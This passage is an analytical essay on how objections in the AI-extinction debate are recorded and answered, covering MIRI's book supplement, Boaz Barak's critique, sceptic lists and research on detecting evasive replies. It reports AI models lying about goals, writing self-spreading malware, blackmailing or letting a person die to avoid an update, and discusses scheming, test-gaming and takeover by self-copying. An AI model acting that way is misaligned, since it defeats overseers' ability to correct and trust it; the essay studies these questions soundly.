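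But the text includes hardly any of the replies. If real-world feedback is the bottleneck, the forecasters need to explain how automated researchers would get around it, and the text includes no such explanation. A reader asked Kapoor and Narayanan why the bottleneck would be so tight when the world is full of sensors and AI systems already in use. The same reader asked the forecasters whether AI that did 70% of research tasks would be enough to produce the acceleration they forecast if people still had to supply the new ideas. These questions are good candidates for cruxes. The authors said they were still working on measurements that would give an early indication of which future is coming.

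Other objections are missing altogether. Titotal's criticisms of the growth curve do not appear, although a footnote lists improvements to the timelines model as one reason the forecasters' dates had moved later. The text doesn't discuss whether an AI with the wrong goals would kill people, as it does in one ending of AI 2027. It also doesn't address whether governments should pause AI development or sign a treaty, which the forecasters were urging a year later.

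Everyone who signed the joint text agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the forecasters agreed "only barely". In November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. Such AI would come close to meeting the joint text's definition of strong AGI, so anyone near the top of that range no longer holds the shared position. Any record that listed this point as agreed in 2025 would need to list it as open again.

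## Lists of objections and replies kept by each side

Writers who keep hearing the same objections often publish a rebuttal list, which gives a reply to each objection, and point people to it. The AI 2027 forecasters, by contrast, had one long critique to answer.

One such list accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The communications team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, assembled the list as an online supplement. It has a page for each chapter of the book, with answers to common questions and some longer discussions. MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* tells readers that they needn't read it all and can submit a question if something important is missing.

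The people defending the book therefore choose the objections, word them and answer them. Their wording isn't always neutral. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* calls ideas about how superintelligence might still benefit humanity "hopes and copes", although *Resources for Chapter 11* uses the kinder phrase "proposed reasons for optimism". The chapter pages also leave out questions that the book answers. According to *Resources for Chapter 4*, one of these is how natural selection differs from gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers. Anyone looking for that question there has to buy the book or find a longer discussion under a different title.

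Neither that discussion nor the entry on current models names a critic who holds the objection or records a response from the other side. The discussion mentions that its authors were finishing it in August 2025, but the entry has no date of its own. Their notes cite many other sources, including news stories, AI companies' safety reports and a 1966 biology book.

### The analogy with human evolution

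Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI for a purpose won't make it want that purpose. Their main analogy is natural selection, which shaped people purely to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than natural selection. A breeder has an aim, watches how the animals turn out and can choose again, none of which is true of natural selection. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the other half of the analogy, arguing that people do care about something close to passing on their genes, so evolution's aim may have carried over rather well.

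MIRI's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but argues that this makes the outlook worse. Natural selection had to fit all its instructions for building a person into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes at two bits per base. Our ancestors needed to look friendly, and genes for real friendliness took much less space than complete instructions for faking it. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck. The language model Llama 3.1 405B, which MIRI discusses, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. That leaves ample room to store what a friendly person would say without making the model friendly.

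This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to become kind the way people did. It does little against the breeding argument, which is that developers can inspect the result and try again. MIRI's reply addresses people who want to raise AI in simulated tribes so that it acquires human values, and it doesn't mention a breeder. In another entry, MIRI does respond directly on whether people care about their genes, pointing to birth control and collapsing birth rates.

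A list with a single heading for evolution would combine several different arguments. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the analogy that AI abilities will leap ahead as human abilities did. Even if he is right, the book's argument about contraception could still be correct. Another critic asked whether the analogy predicts anything about neural networks apart from doom, arguing that it can't even distinguish one training algorithm from another. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* responds with a list of matches, some of which it describes as tenuous. For example, people who try to fool a network usually beat those who defend it, and evolution is full of similar arms races. However, it is easier to find a match afterwards than to predict one.

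The objection is partly answered. To answer it fully, MIRI would have to explain why a breeder's advantages don't carry over to AI developers. Researchers could also help by training a model towards a known goal, correcting it whenever it strayed, and then testing whether the goal persisted in conditions new to the model.

### Gradual progress and the chance to fix mistakes

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. His main objection to the book is that Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI sharply into systems too weak to matter and systems too strong to stop. He says that AI abilities have so far grown continuously, and that different skills have passed the human level at different times. He expects people to have better AI to defend themselves with as the danger grows, and to see accidents well before an AI can kill everyone,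 so they will have more than one chance to get it right.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap he cares about is between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Crossing the gap slowly doesn't remove the need for safety methods to work on the far side. Another commenter pasted the supplement's entry, "A Closer Look at Before And After", which compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses power. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so the test shows little about what he would do with an army.

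Barak answered that there will be many Bobs. He expected them to start as interns, become managers, and perhaps run a town and then a province. The story works only if each one hides its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thought it much more likely that people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

The discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* went much further than the supplement does. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its chances of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts when the estimate reaches 23%. Until day 23, everything looks fine. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will act on day 18, when the real chance is 18%. If the developers survive, they can study the failure. Barak replied that the example assumes a single AI that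 cares only about taking over, and that with many copies at several companies, some would probably get caught early.

Another commenter asked what would happen if AI systems above ability level X could reliably hide their intentions, but takeover became possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, and their findings would have to hold up to Y. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study but still expected useful results, even if the result is that the problem gets worse with scale. A co-author of Barak's paper on scheming was more pessimistic, expecting the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress.

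By the end, Barak accepted that AI deeply built into the world's infrastructure could cause extinction if it all turned malicious at once, and he did not expect success by default. He still maintained that failures would come in increasing sizes and that people could learn from them. One sceptical reader had conceded that the two regimes differ but doubted that the difference matters much, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

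I would mark the original objection, that gradual progress allows more than one chance, as answered, because Yudkowsky's reply explains why his argument doesn't depend on the speed of the crossing. Barak's narrower objection, that weaker systems will reveal the problem in time, is only partly answered. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* says that a clear disaster would almost have to come from an AI much dumber than one that could kill everyone. This is a reason to doubt that lessons from weaker systems will transfer, but it doesn't show that they won't.

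Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, said he would change his mind and agree that people had several chances to learn if he expected AI systems to repeatedly scheme against their developers, seize a data centre and get caught before one succeeded. He expects progress to be continuous but too fast for that. A safety method that worked on several generations of models and then failed without warning on the next would be evidence against people having several chances.

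The supplement's entry omits this exchange and the names of people who share Barak's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* names two, Jan Leike of Anthropic and the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and reports that fewer people now expect to have to get AI right the first time. MIRI had also received a related objection in the comments on its essay *The Problem*, where a critic said that three years of working with near-human AI would make it far more complicated to say whether a takeover was likely.

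### The good behaviour of today's models

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that developers are already getting AI to do what people intend. The traditional worry was that a system pushed hard towards an imperfect measure of success would come to value the wrong things. Developers have pushed harder and harder, yet the resulting models are "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest 12-year-old. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them elsewhere.

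In the supplement, MIRI's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* replies that an AI that cares about people and an AI with strange drives that usually coincide with helpfulness would both behave well most of the time. If the caring one behaved well in 99% of ordinary conversations and the strange one in 98%, a good conversation would be almost no evidence either way, but a bad one would be twice as likely to come from the strange AI. MIRI therefore looks at bad cases, and lists many from 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models chose to let a person die, or acted out the choice, to avoid an update. ChatGPT fed some users' delusions, although it would say when asked that doing so is harmful.

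The last example is the best one for MIRI's purpose, because it separates knowing what is right from doing it. But the list doesn't fully answer the objection, because critics rely on a trend and the list doesn't show whether incidents are becoming rarer as models improve. The most relevant evidence is in a note, where MIRI quotes Anthropic's finding that extreme behaviour was rare in the final Claude Opus 4 but more common than in earlier models. That supports MIRI, at least for 2025. MIRI also attributes the opposing view to "labs" and describes it as the theory that making AI nice is easy, which is a simpler claim to rebut than those in the essays above.

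The entry ends with a warning that lessons from current models may not transfer to superintelligence. If they don't, the blackmail and malware cases are somewhat weaker evidence about superintelligence, and so are the cases of good behavior. MIRI can fairly respond that it needs the bad cases only to show that the method doesn't reliably produce what developers want. MIRI's *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* adds that an AI could act nice 95% of the time and still lead to disaster.

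This objection is also partly answered. Researchers could make progress on it by running the same difficult tests on each new generation of models, including tests that the developers had never seen. A steady fall in the results towards zero would strengthen the objection, and a rise would largely answer it.

Dates matter more here than in the other two cases, since every model on MIRI's list is from 2025 or earlier. Quoted statements can also become outdated. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement, written by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that current methods won't scale to superintelligence. Leike now says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. He could consistently believe both, but a reader who saw only the older statement would misunderstand his current position.

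### A sceptic's list

Sceptics keep lists too. *Against Doom & Pause AI* (Gyges, 2026) collects essays by several writers against the view that advanced AI will "almost certainly" kill everyone and that the only rational response is a ban. Gyges's rule for inclusion is that entries should hardly overlap, and each should matter enough that the case for doom would be considerably stronger if that entry were wrong. Gyges says the entry about energy seems the weakest.

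Otherwise the list has the same faults as MIRI's. Gyges chose the wording of the claim under attack, and "almost certainly" leaves out the many worried people who don't go that far. The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 20%. Gyges names the sceptics and quotes them at length, but records none of the existing replies.

**Each generation of AI can help control the next.** "AI is easy to control", the essay Gyges quotes for this claim, says the process could continue up to very high levels of ability. A reader of the essay asked which systems it was about. The reader was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but worried about far smarter ones that behave well in the laboratory and are then released into a world where many of their interactions are hard to monitor. The quoted passage explicitly includes superhuman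 AI, which answers the question, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens outside the laboratory. The entry is partly answered at best, because the reader described a danger without showing that AI helpers would fail to contain it.

Gyges's list includes the objection that computers in 2026 can understand what people want, which they couldn't do ten years ago. MIRI had argued before the list appeared that an AI can predict what friendly people will say without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. That answers the objection as an argument that AI will do what people want. But some arguments for concern start from the difficulty of telling a machine what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. The objection is strong against that step, and MIRI's reply doesn't address it.

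The shaky entry is about "FOOM", the old idea that an AI in a basement could rapidly improve itself past the rest of humanity. Gyges points out that modern AI needs far too much electricity for that, so perhaps five companies are worth watching rather than thousands of basements. This is a real objection to the basement scenario, but AI 2027 puts the same acceleration inside a company with its own data centres, where the power supply is less of an obstacle.

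Gyges concludes that believers in doom have no test that could prove them wrong and will always change their criteria once those are met. Barak had asked them for such a test, and one commenter offered two. The first would be met if models failed almost none of the safety tests that are within their abilities, and the second if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. Either result would substantially change the commenter's expectations, but the first probably wouldn't change their overall view, so Gyges is partly right.

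### Three popular arguments in premises and conclusions

Sceptical arguments in newspapers and interviews may never reach a list kept by someone who has thought hard about them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any academic work that developed such arguments rigorously. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they took the three arguments they considered most popular, wrote each out as numbered premises and tested the premises.

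Melanie Mitchell made the distraction argument at the Munk Debate, apparently without getting a direct reply. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and draws politicians towards hypothetical AI, all of which distracts people from the harm AI does today. They ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that better than warnings about extinction do. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the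 argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs exist. Much of the evidence comes from a single 2023 blog post and a few political examples, so I would call the argument answered but not refuted.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. On this view, we have other reasons to guard against those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues object that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. They add that if defenders of the argument count every possible accident as human frailty, the first premise becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. They accept that reducing human error would reduce many risks from AI, but deny that the conclusion about superintelligence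 follows.

According to the checkpoints argument, humanity will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. People could decline to build it, keep control of its resources, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it weapons or switch it off. Steven Pinker's version is simply "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives are nearly worthless, since it could earn money, get weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone switched it off. Not building it is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to stop, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

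This last reply depends on defining superintelligence as better than people at almost everything, including persuasion. Someone like Barak would put most of the checkpoints earlier, among systems that are dangerous but still beatable. The paper covers those systems only briefly, so it only partly answers the argument.

The method makes the arguments easier to assess than a list of quotations would, but it also makes it harder to track whose objections have been answered. Swoboda and colleagues say they care less about what any particular critic meant than about the underlying logic. Nobody in the paper is committed to all the premises, so Mitchell could reply to the verdict on distraction that it wasn't her argument. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. That doesn't make the verdicts wrong, though a sceptic might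 have built the arguments differently.

### The bias in one-sided lists, and Temple's proposal

Even an honest person keeping a list for one side has good reasons to include the objections they can answer, in the form that is easiest to answer. A strong objection takes longer to answer, and an objection that nobody on the team finds persuasive is hard to state well. Each entry also ends with that side's reply, because nobody updates it when the critic responds. Under Dung's rules, a reply with no recorded attack is accepted, so each side's list will tend to show that side winning. Maps kept by third parties can avoid this, but they need funding.

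Links to critiques would remove some of the bias with little effort. In its reading list *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the supplement next to critiques by Joe Carlsmith, by Will MacAskill, and by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. If MIRI linked each entry to the best critique of it, with a date, readers could at least find the opposing arguments.

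Even without links, a list makes a dispute easier to follow. Under Barak's post, a commenter told Yudkowsky that they had often seen him make his argument in passing but never in depth. Another commenter pointed to the entry about Bob. Everyone could then quote the same few paragraphs, and Barak could respond to the comparison with a dictator rather than rely on his memory of what Yudkowsky believes. Stable wording also makes it harder for the defender to change the argument unnoticed, provided that old versions remain available.

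A list doesn't settle what happens when a critic reads an entry and thinks it is wrong. The writer Elliot Temple has proposed that people who argue in public should publish a policy for answering criticism. His test is whether they have a way to find out that they are mistaken if someone else already knows it and is willing to tell them. In the policy, they could state which criticisms they will answer, what critics should do first, and when a discussion may end. A reply can be a link to an existing answer, even someone else's, as long as the person who links to it takes responsibility for any errors.

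A rebuttal list can supply the stored answers for such a policy. MIRI's button lets readers submit questions, but it doesn't commit MIRI to answering them. A list's maintainers could promise to reply within three months to anyone who quotes an entry and identifies the sentence they think is false. This would also make silence more informative, because people could no longer attribute a missing reply to the critic being one of thousands.

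Answering objections takes time, and people who write their own policies for answering critics can set conditions that few critics will meet. Temple's reuse of old answers helps much less with new objections than with familiar ones. Kokotajlo asked Barak for examples of the failures Barak expected to see before the first irrecoverable one. Both said they were short of time, and Barak's reply gave no examples. With a policy, readers could at least have known whether he meant to return to the question.

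## Detecting replies that avoid the question

A published policy can commit people to answering their critics, but they may still reply to something other than the criticism. Politicians do this so often that researchers have studied it for decades. Peter Bull's 2003 review of five studies found that politicians gave clear replies to 39–46% of questions in television interviews, compared with 70–89% for other people. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) cite these figures to explain why they ran CLARITY, a competition for software that recognises evasive answers. CLARITY was part of SemEval, a series of contests in analysing the meaning of text, and 124 teams registered for it.

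### Nine kinds of reply

Most of the data in *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) comes from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, collected from the White House website. Interviewers often ask several questions at once, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split these into single questions, each paired with its part of the answer. An expert in political discourse trained three annotators, who checked the splits and labelled the answers. The researchers also added 31 pairs that they had altered to suggest the wrong label, to test whether the annotators were reading the original transcripts as well as the pairs, and the annotators passed.

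Teams trained their systems on 3,448 pairs and tried them on another 308. The organisers then added 237 new pairs for the final test. Removing duplicates from the first two sets leaves only 2,061 pairs, according to *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026), so the data may be less varied than its size suggests.

Every answer has one of three clarity levels and one of nine types. In the invented examples below, an interviewer asks the head of an AI company, "Would you cancel a release if the model resisted shutdown in tests?"

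| Clarity level | Type | Example | Share of training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, we would cancel it." | 31% |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "We cancelled the last one for less." | 14% |
| Ambivalent | General | "Safety guides everything we do." | 11% |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "We would cancel it in Europe." | 2% |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Our revenue doubled last year." | 20% |
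| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Shutdown tests matter, and our testing team is the best in the industry." | 11% |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | "I won't discuss hypothetical cases." | 4% |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | "I don't know. The board would decide." | 3% |
| Clear non-reply | Asking for clarification | "Do you mean a public release?" | 3% |

An ambivalent reply isn't always evasive. The implicit answer in the table, for example, gives the information, but the listener has to infer it, and the speaker could later deny having promised anything. The labels describe only how clear an answer is, so annotators don't have to judge whether the speaker meant to mislead.

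Someone tracking objections could translate most of these types into statuses. General talk, dodging and deflection would all count as deflected, a broader category than the competition's "deflection". A partial reply would usually count as partly answered. Explicit replies are harder to translate. "Yes, we would cancel it" fully answers a question, but "No, you're wrong" is an equally explicit reply to an objection and gives no reason against it. The scheme also has no type for a concession.

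### Human agreement and the systems' scores

All three annotators labelled the 308 pairs in the second set. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that all three chose the same type for 40.6% of the answers, two of them agreed on 48.7%, and all three differed on 10.7%. It follows that two annotators picked at random agreed about 57% of the time. By chance alone they would have agreed about 18% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

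κ = (0.568 − 0.182) / (1 − 0.182) ≈ 0.47

Annotators agreed on the three clarity levels with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they hardly ever confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. Their most common disagreement about types was between general and implicit (24 cases), followed by explicit and implicit (23 cases). Annotators who disagree about whether an answer is general or implicit disagree about whether the speaker answered at all.

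Because of such disagreements, the rules on SemEval's *CLARITY* page count a system's label as correct if it matches any annotator's. The organisers then calculated an F1 score for each type:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's best system labelled 12 of the 308 answers as dodging and was right about 10, so its precision, the share of its labels that were correct, was 0.83. The set contained 54 dodges, so its recall, the share of dodges it found, was only 0.19. Its F1, which combines the two, was 0.30. The final score, macro F1, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each answer type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

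| Team | Three clarity levels | Nine types |
|---|---|---|
| TeleAI, winner of both contests | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Tran Tan and Dinh Thien | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Syed and Pedersen | 0.76 | 0.28 |

TeleAI won on the nine types with a score of 0.68, and the runner-up scored 0.61. TeleAI also clearly beat the revised baseline of 0.57 that Tran Tan and Dinh Thien give. Thomas and colleagues at first reported that TeleAI only equalled their 2024 baseline, but that baseline seems to have been a score for the three clarity levels, which a model had worked out from the nine types.

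TeleAI used a language model in stages. It first separated out the three kinds of clear non-reply and rechecked the doubtful ones. It then sorted everything else, using prompts with definitions, warnings about easily confused types, and borderline examples. Finally, the team looked up the clarity level for each type. Several other leading teams also sorted replies by type, the harder problem, before assigning clarity levels. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a checklist that a team tied for second on the clarity levels gave its models. The checklist covers whether the answer matches the topic, whether it is direct, whether the information can be inferred, whether the speaker refuses or shifts blame, and whether the answer covers every part of the question. People could use the same checklist when they read a reply to an objection.

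The score of 0.89 is of limited use for tracking objections because the "ambivalent" level includes both implicit answers, which give the information, and dodges, which don't. A system can confuse the two without lowering its score on the clarity levels, but a tracker who confused them would mark an ignored objection as answered. The nine-type scores are therefore the relevant ones. They date from January 2026, and newer models may well do better, although a system can't be much more reliable than the labels it has to match.

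### Substantial talk without an answer

Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, used a small model with 184 million parameters. A bug led them to choose their first nine-type system more or less at random, and fixing it did not improve their final score. Their results on the clarity levels are more informative, and the errors they list show that the system can mistake a confident reply for a clear answer. In 2016 an interviewer asked the president whether he would appoint a nominee during a recess if the nominee did not get a hearing. He replied that there was plenty of time for the regular process and that he expected a vote. The system labelled this a clear reply, although he had not said yes or no. It made the same mistake with a reply from 2006, "Enough for the Government to succeed", which was given when someone asked whether there was a specific target for reducing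 violence.

The system made the opposite error with blunt answers. The final test included some older interviews. In one from 1953, somebody asked about the phrase "a billion dollar steal", and the system labeled this reply ambivalent: "You left off two zeros. It's a hundred billion dollars."

The larger model that Tran Tan and Dinh Thien used tended to over-interpret vague language. When it missed a dodge, it most often labelled the answer implicit. In one exchange, an interviewer asked whether budget pressures might compromise American plans for the region, and the speaker talked about being in Asia and valuing the alliance. The model treated this as an implied "no", while the annotators labelled it general talk. A sympathetic reader of an essay about AI can make the same mistake and piece together an answer the writer never gave.

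Some of the model's answers that were counted as errors may have been correct. When an interviewer asked a president whether he would campaign against Senator Joe Lieberman, the president said, "I'm going to stay out of Connecticut." Two annotators called this a dodge. The third annotator and the model called it implicit, because Connecticut was Lieberman's state. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien find "implicit" easier to defend, and they seem to be right.

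A judge also needs to know the subject. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, someone is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and answers that Bernanke is doing a great job. A judge who doesn't know that Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve will think the speaker changed the subject. Replies in the AI debate often refer to people, papers and old arguments in this way.

### Five ways to reframe a dispute

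*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) distinguishes speakers who openly decline to answer from those whose failure to answer isn't obvious. Reframing is especially hard to spot because the speaker stays on the subject and seems to engage with the critic. Five kinds matter most here. The examples are invented, except for Melanie Mitchell's argument at the Munk Debate.

Some replies avoid an objection by changing the strength of the claim. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey, land that was hard to defend, represents an exciting claim, and the motte, a tower that was easy to defend, represents a modest one. A speaker retreats to the modest claim when critics attack and returns to the exciting one when they leave. For example, a sceptic writes that language models only repeat their training data.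 When a critic points to a new theorem that a model has proved, the sceptic replies that models obviously depend on their data, then repeats the original claim a week later.

Scott Alexander helped popularise the term "motte and bailey", and returned to it in the Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel explained that he was describing a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, rather than a fallacy in a single argument. He therefore thinks it fair to criticise people who share a doctrine even if some of them defend the motte and others the bailey. That may be reasonable when criticising a movement, but a record of objections has to track what each person has claimed. For example, a researcher who has only ever said that AI could be dangerous has not retreated from someone else's claim that it certainly will be.

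A reply can avoid an objection by answering a weaker version of it. For example, a critic objects that an AI model may recognise safety tests and behave better during them. The developer replies that safety tests are not useless, since they have caught many faults, but the critic never said they were useless.

Some replies avoid the question by shifting from whether a claim is true to whether discussing it is useful. For example, Mitchell's point about distraction from present harms doesn't address an argument that AI could cause extinction, though it is a good reply to someone who asks what newspapers should cover.

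A reply can avoid an objection by shifting the burden of proof. For example, a company says that its model has no hidden goals, and a critic objects that the company's tests couldn't detect them. If the company replies, "Then prove that it has some," it is asking the critic for evidence, even though the company made the claim and is responsible for supporting it.

Some replies avoid an objection by questioning the critic's motives. For example, a critic might object that other countries would ignore a proposed ban on advanced AI, and the campaigner behind the ban might reply that the critic owns shares in a chipmaker. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't affect whether other countries would comply. Motives matter more when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as with a company's account of tests that nobody else can repeat.

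It often helps to ask whether the critic could agree with the whole reply and still press the objection. The shareholder could admit to owning the shares, and the critic of safety tests could agree that they catch many faults. When the speaker has changed the claim, this test isn't enough to show evasion, because an honest clarification also changes the claim.

### The restatement check

Someone tracking objections can tell a dodge from a clarification by writing down the original claim, the objection and the new claim, then checking whether the objection still applies when restated against the new claim and whether the speaker has openly given up the old one.

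| Objection applies to the new claim? | Old claim openly given up? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deflected |
| No | Yes | Conceded, with a narrower claim in its place |
| Yes | Either | The reframing has not answered it |

Suppose a campaigner writes that people will almost certainly lose control of AI within ten years, so the young shouldn't bother saving for retirement. A critic objects that to justify near-certainty, the campaigner must show that every method of control is likely to fail, and the campaigner has discussed only one. The campaigner replies, "Nobody can guarantee that we will stay in control."

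The objection doesn't apply to that sentence, which could be true even if most methods of control were likely to work. But the reply is a deflection, because the campaigner has not withdrawn the claim of near-certainty and still gives the advice that depends on it.

Putting the new claim into the rest of the argument makes the problem easier to see. Shackel replaced "truth" throughout a passage by the philosopher Michel Foucault with Foucault's own definition of the word, which made the exciting statements mundane. In the campaigner's case, the argument becomes that young people shouldn't save for retirement because nobody can guarantee that we will stay in control of AI. But people save for retirement even though nobody can guarantee that there will be no nuclear war.

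Suppose a sceptic writes that AI systems can't carry out plans, so they can't threaten anyone. A critic objects that coding agents already plan and finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day. The sceptic answers, "You're right, and I withdraw that. My claim is that they can't yet carry out a plan lasting months without human help."

A day's programming doesn't show that a system could work alone for months, so the objection doesn't apply to the new claim. The sceptic has also explicitly given up the old claim. This is a legitimate clarification, and the tracker should record the objection as conceded and open a new entry for the narrower claim. The sceptic's conclusion also needs correcting, because a system might do a lot of harm with a plan that takes a day.

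In a reply to Scott Alexander about argument maps, Jamie Joyce openly changed the claim from one about arguers to one about readers. Alexander's objection that new tools rarely attract users still applies, because it covers both groups.

The check depends on knowing what the original claim was. If a sentence was ambiguous, the critic may have misread it, and the reply "I didn't mean that" may be true. The best guide to what the writer meant is then the conclusions they drew at the time, since some may follow only from the stronger reading. Writers also rarely withdraw a claim openly. Eli Lifland crossed out a sentence about the AI 2027 forecast and wrote a correction, but many people stop repeating a claim without saying why, and readers have to guess whether they still believe it.

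Software might be able to do part of this work. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model judges can find a single flaw planted in one of two long conversations. One type of flaw is a later statement that contradicts an earlier, correct one by shifting a qualifier or reframing it. Another is evasion, where the answer cites minor details and avoids the central claim. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the faulty turn and the type of flaw. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw every time. A tracker could plant motte-and-bailey retreats in real exchanges about AI and score model judges the same way.

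### From interviews to essays

The competition gave every system a short question and its answer, but a tracker has to find both the objection and the reply. An objection to an argument about AI may have several parts spread over four pages of an essay, and the reply may come in a podcast a year later. Separating an interviewer's questions is much easier, yet Thomas and colleagues found errors in 11.4% of the passages that ChatGPT had divided. The models they tested scored up to 0.16 higher when the interviewer asked only one question, although the annotators agreed about equally well in both cases.

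Each pair in the data also stands alone, so a system can detect whether a president answered a question but not whether he has retreated from what he said last month. Essayists' replies are easier to assess than presidents' because essayists usually explain their reasons and often quote the passage they are replying to. Criticisms in peer reviews and authors' replies to them resemble the AI debate more closely in this respect.

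Thomas and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over even to press briefings or parliamentary debates, and that nobody should treat a system's label as sufficient evidence against a politician. The same caution should apply to AI researchers and companies. The competition's data consists of presidential interviews, so anyone applying such a system to the AI debate would first have to test it there. Comment threads would be a good place to start, because the objection and the reply are next to each other. The annotators should include people from both sides, to show whether they disagree more about a reply when it comes from an opponent.

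## Checking whether a rebuttal resolves a criticism

Scientific journals and conferences keep better records of objections than participants in the AI safety debate do. Reviewers list a paper's weaknesses, the authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers can then respond or change their scores. Some venues publish the whole exchange, so outsiders can compare what a reviewer asked for with what the authors supplied.

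Rebuttal Bench tests whether AI models can make that comparison. An AI research agent built it under human direction, in a project that Meta researchers described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026). A model reads the reviewers' comments on one paper and the authors' rebuttal, and splits the comments into separate concerns. It then marks each concern resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. It must also identify the kind of evidence the authors gave and any tactic they used to avoid the request.

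An objection is "resolved" only if the authors supply evidence or change the text in a way that fully satisfies the request. This is stricter than "answered", because arguing against the objection isn't enough.

### The red nucleus task

One task uses a paper in *Nature Communications* about the red nucleus, a part of the midbrain that helps control movement. The reviewer raised three concerns.

| The reviewer wanted | The authors supplied | Correct status, according to the benchmark |
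|---|---|---|
| Proof of exactly where the cells are and what they connect to | Tissue images and a map of where the cells' fibres end | Partially resolved |
| An account of which part of the nucleus controls fine movement | A longer discussion | Partially resolved |
| Recordings from muscles and single cells in alert mice | An admission that they lacked the technical ability | Not resolved |

The first concern depends on a fine distinction between stronger and weaker evidence that cells in the red nucleus connect to the spinal cord. The best evidence would have come from a retrograde tracer, a dye that travels backwards along nerve fibres. If researchers inject it into the spinal cord and it turns up in the red nucleus, the cells there must connect to the spinal cord. The paper instead reports labelling the cells and following their fibres outwards, which the benchmark's reference answer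 treats as real but weaker evidence.

After reading a rebuttal, one reviewer wrote, "I am already satisfied by their answers and I have no further questions." A model loses marks if it cites this sentence as proof that the rebuttal resolved the criticism. The rule makes sense because a reviewer may be tired or polite, or may think the paper is good enough without the extra work.

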